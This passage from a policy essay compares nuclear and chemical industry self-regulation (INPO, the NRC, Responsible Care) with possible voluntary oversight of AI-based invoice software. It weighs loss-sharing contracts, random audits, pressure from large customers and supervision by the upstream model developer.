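| Poor performance is expensive | Seldom | Yes, through insurance and lawsuits | Yes, through insurance and the NRC | Only if customers notice and leave |
| A few companies share one reputation | Partly: many firms, but a few dominate | The same | Yes | No: there are many small firms |

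Invoice software does badly on all four, but firms could improve some of the answers. A firm can agree by contract to bear part of the harm. In the earlier example, version 2 costs a customer £9,000 a month in errors, and the customer pays £1,000 a month for the software. If the firm refunded 5 per cent of those losses, it would give up £450 a month, nearly half its fee, so its managers would have a strong reason to reduce errors. The same contract could cover late-payment charges owed to suppliers, who otherwise have no way to put pressure on the firm.

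Small software firms could not afford inspection on INPO's scale. INPO's budget is about $110 million, or $5 million per member, which is more than many of these firms earn in a year. Random audits would be far cheaper. If 100 firms each paid £500 a year, their trade association could buy ten audits at £5,000 each. Every firm would have a one in ten chance of being audited each year, and the results would give a fair picture of the whole group. The auditors would have to test the software on real invoices, because Responsible Care's certification, which examined management practices, seems to have achieved little.

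The lack of a shared insurer is a harder problem, but large customers could take over some of an insurer's role. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes a voluntary environmental code for American textile manufacturers. About a third of the trade association's members took part, and they tended to supply companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own. A supermarket chain that buys invoice software could similarly insist on an audited error rate, but many customers of a 20-person firm are too small to make such demands.

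An upstream developer has more power than any of these customers, because it could cut off a careless firm's access to the model. It could also collect fault reports from all the firms that rent the model and warn the others. That would reproduce one of INPO's advantages, since firms that rent the same model have some technology in common even if their own code is secret. But the developer would be a less independent supervisor than the NRC, because it earns money from every invoice that its customers' products process. AI companies also have an uneven record of keeping their own voluntary commitments.

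The number of firms may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Nash observes that environmental codes tend to arise in industries where a few very large companies dominate and the public blames the whole industry for one company's failure. Such companies have enough at stake to pay for a programme even if smaller ones contribute nothing. An invoice firm with 20 employees is not in that position, though a large accounting-software company might be.

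A voluntary programme's prospects also depend on the type of harm. A duplicate payment is somewhat like a chemical accident, because the customer can discover it, complain and leave. A payment that reaches a supplier six weeks late is closer to pollution, because the supplier did not choose the software. The gradual loss of human approval across the industry is even harder to control. No single victim can complain about it, no agency collects yearly figures on it, and a firm that keeps its approval steps may lose sales. Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution even though the law required companies to report their emissions, so a voluntary programme for narrow tools is much more likely to prevent duplicate payments than to slow the move toward autonomy.
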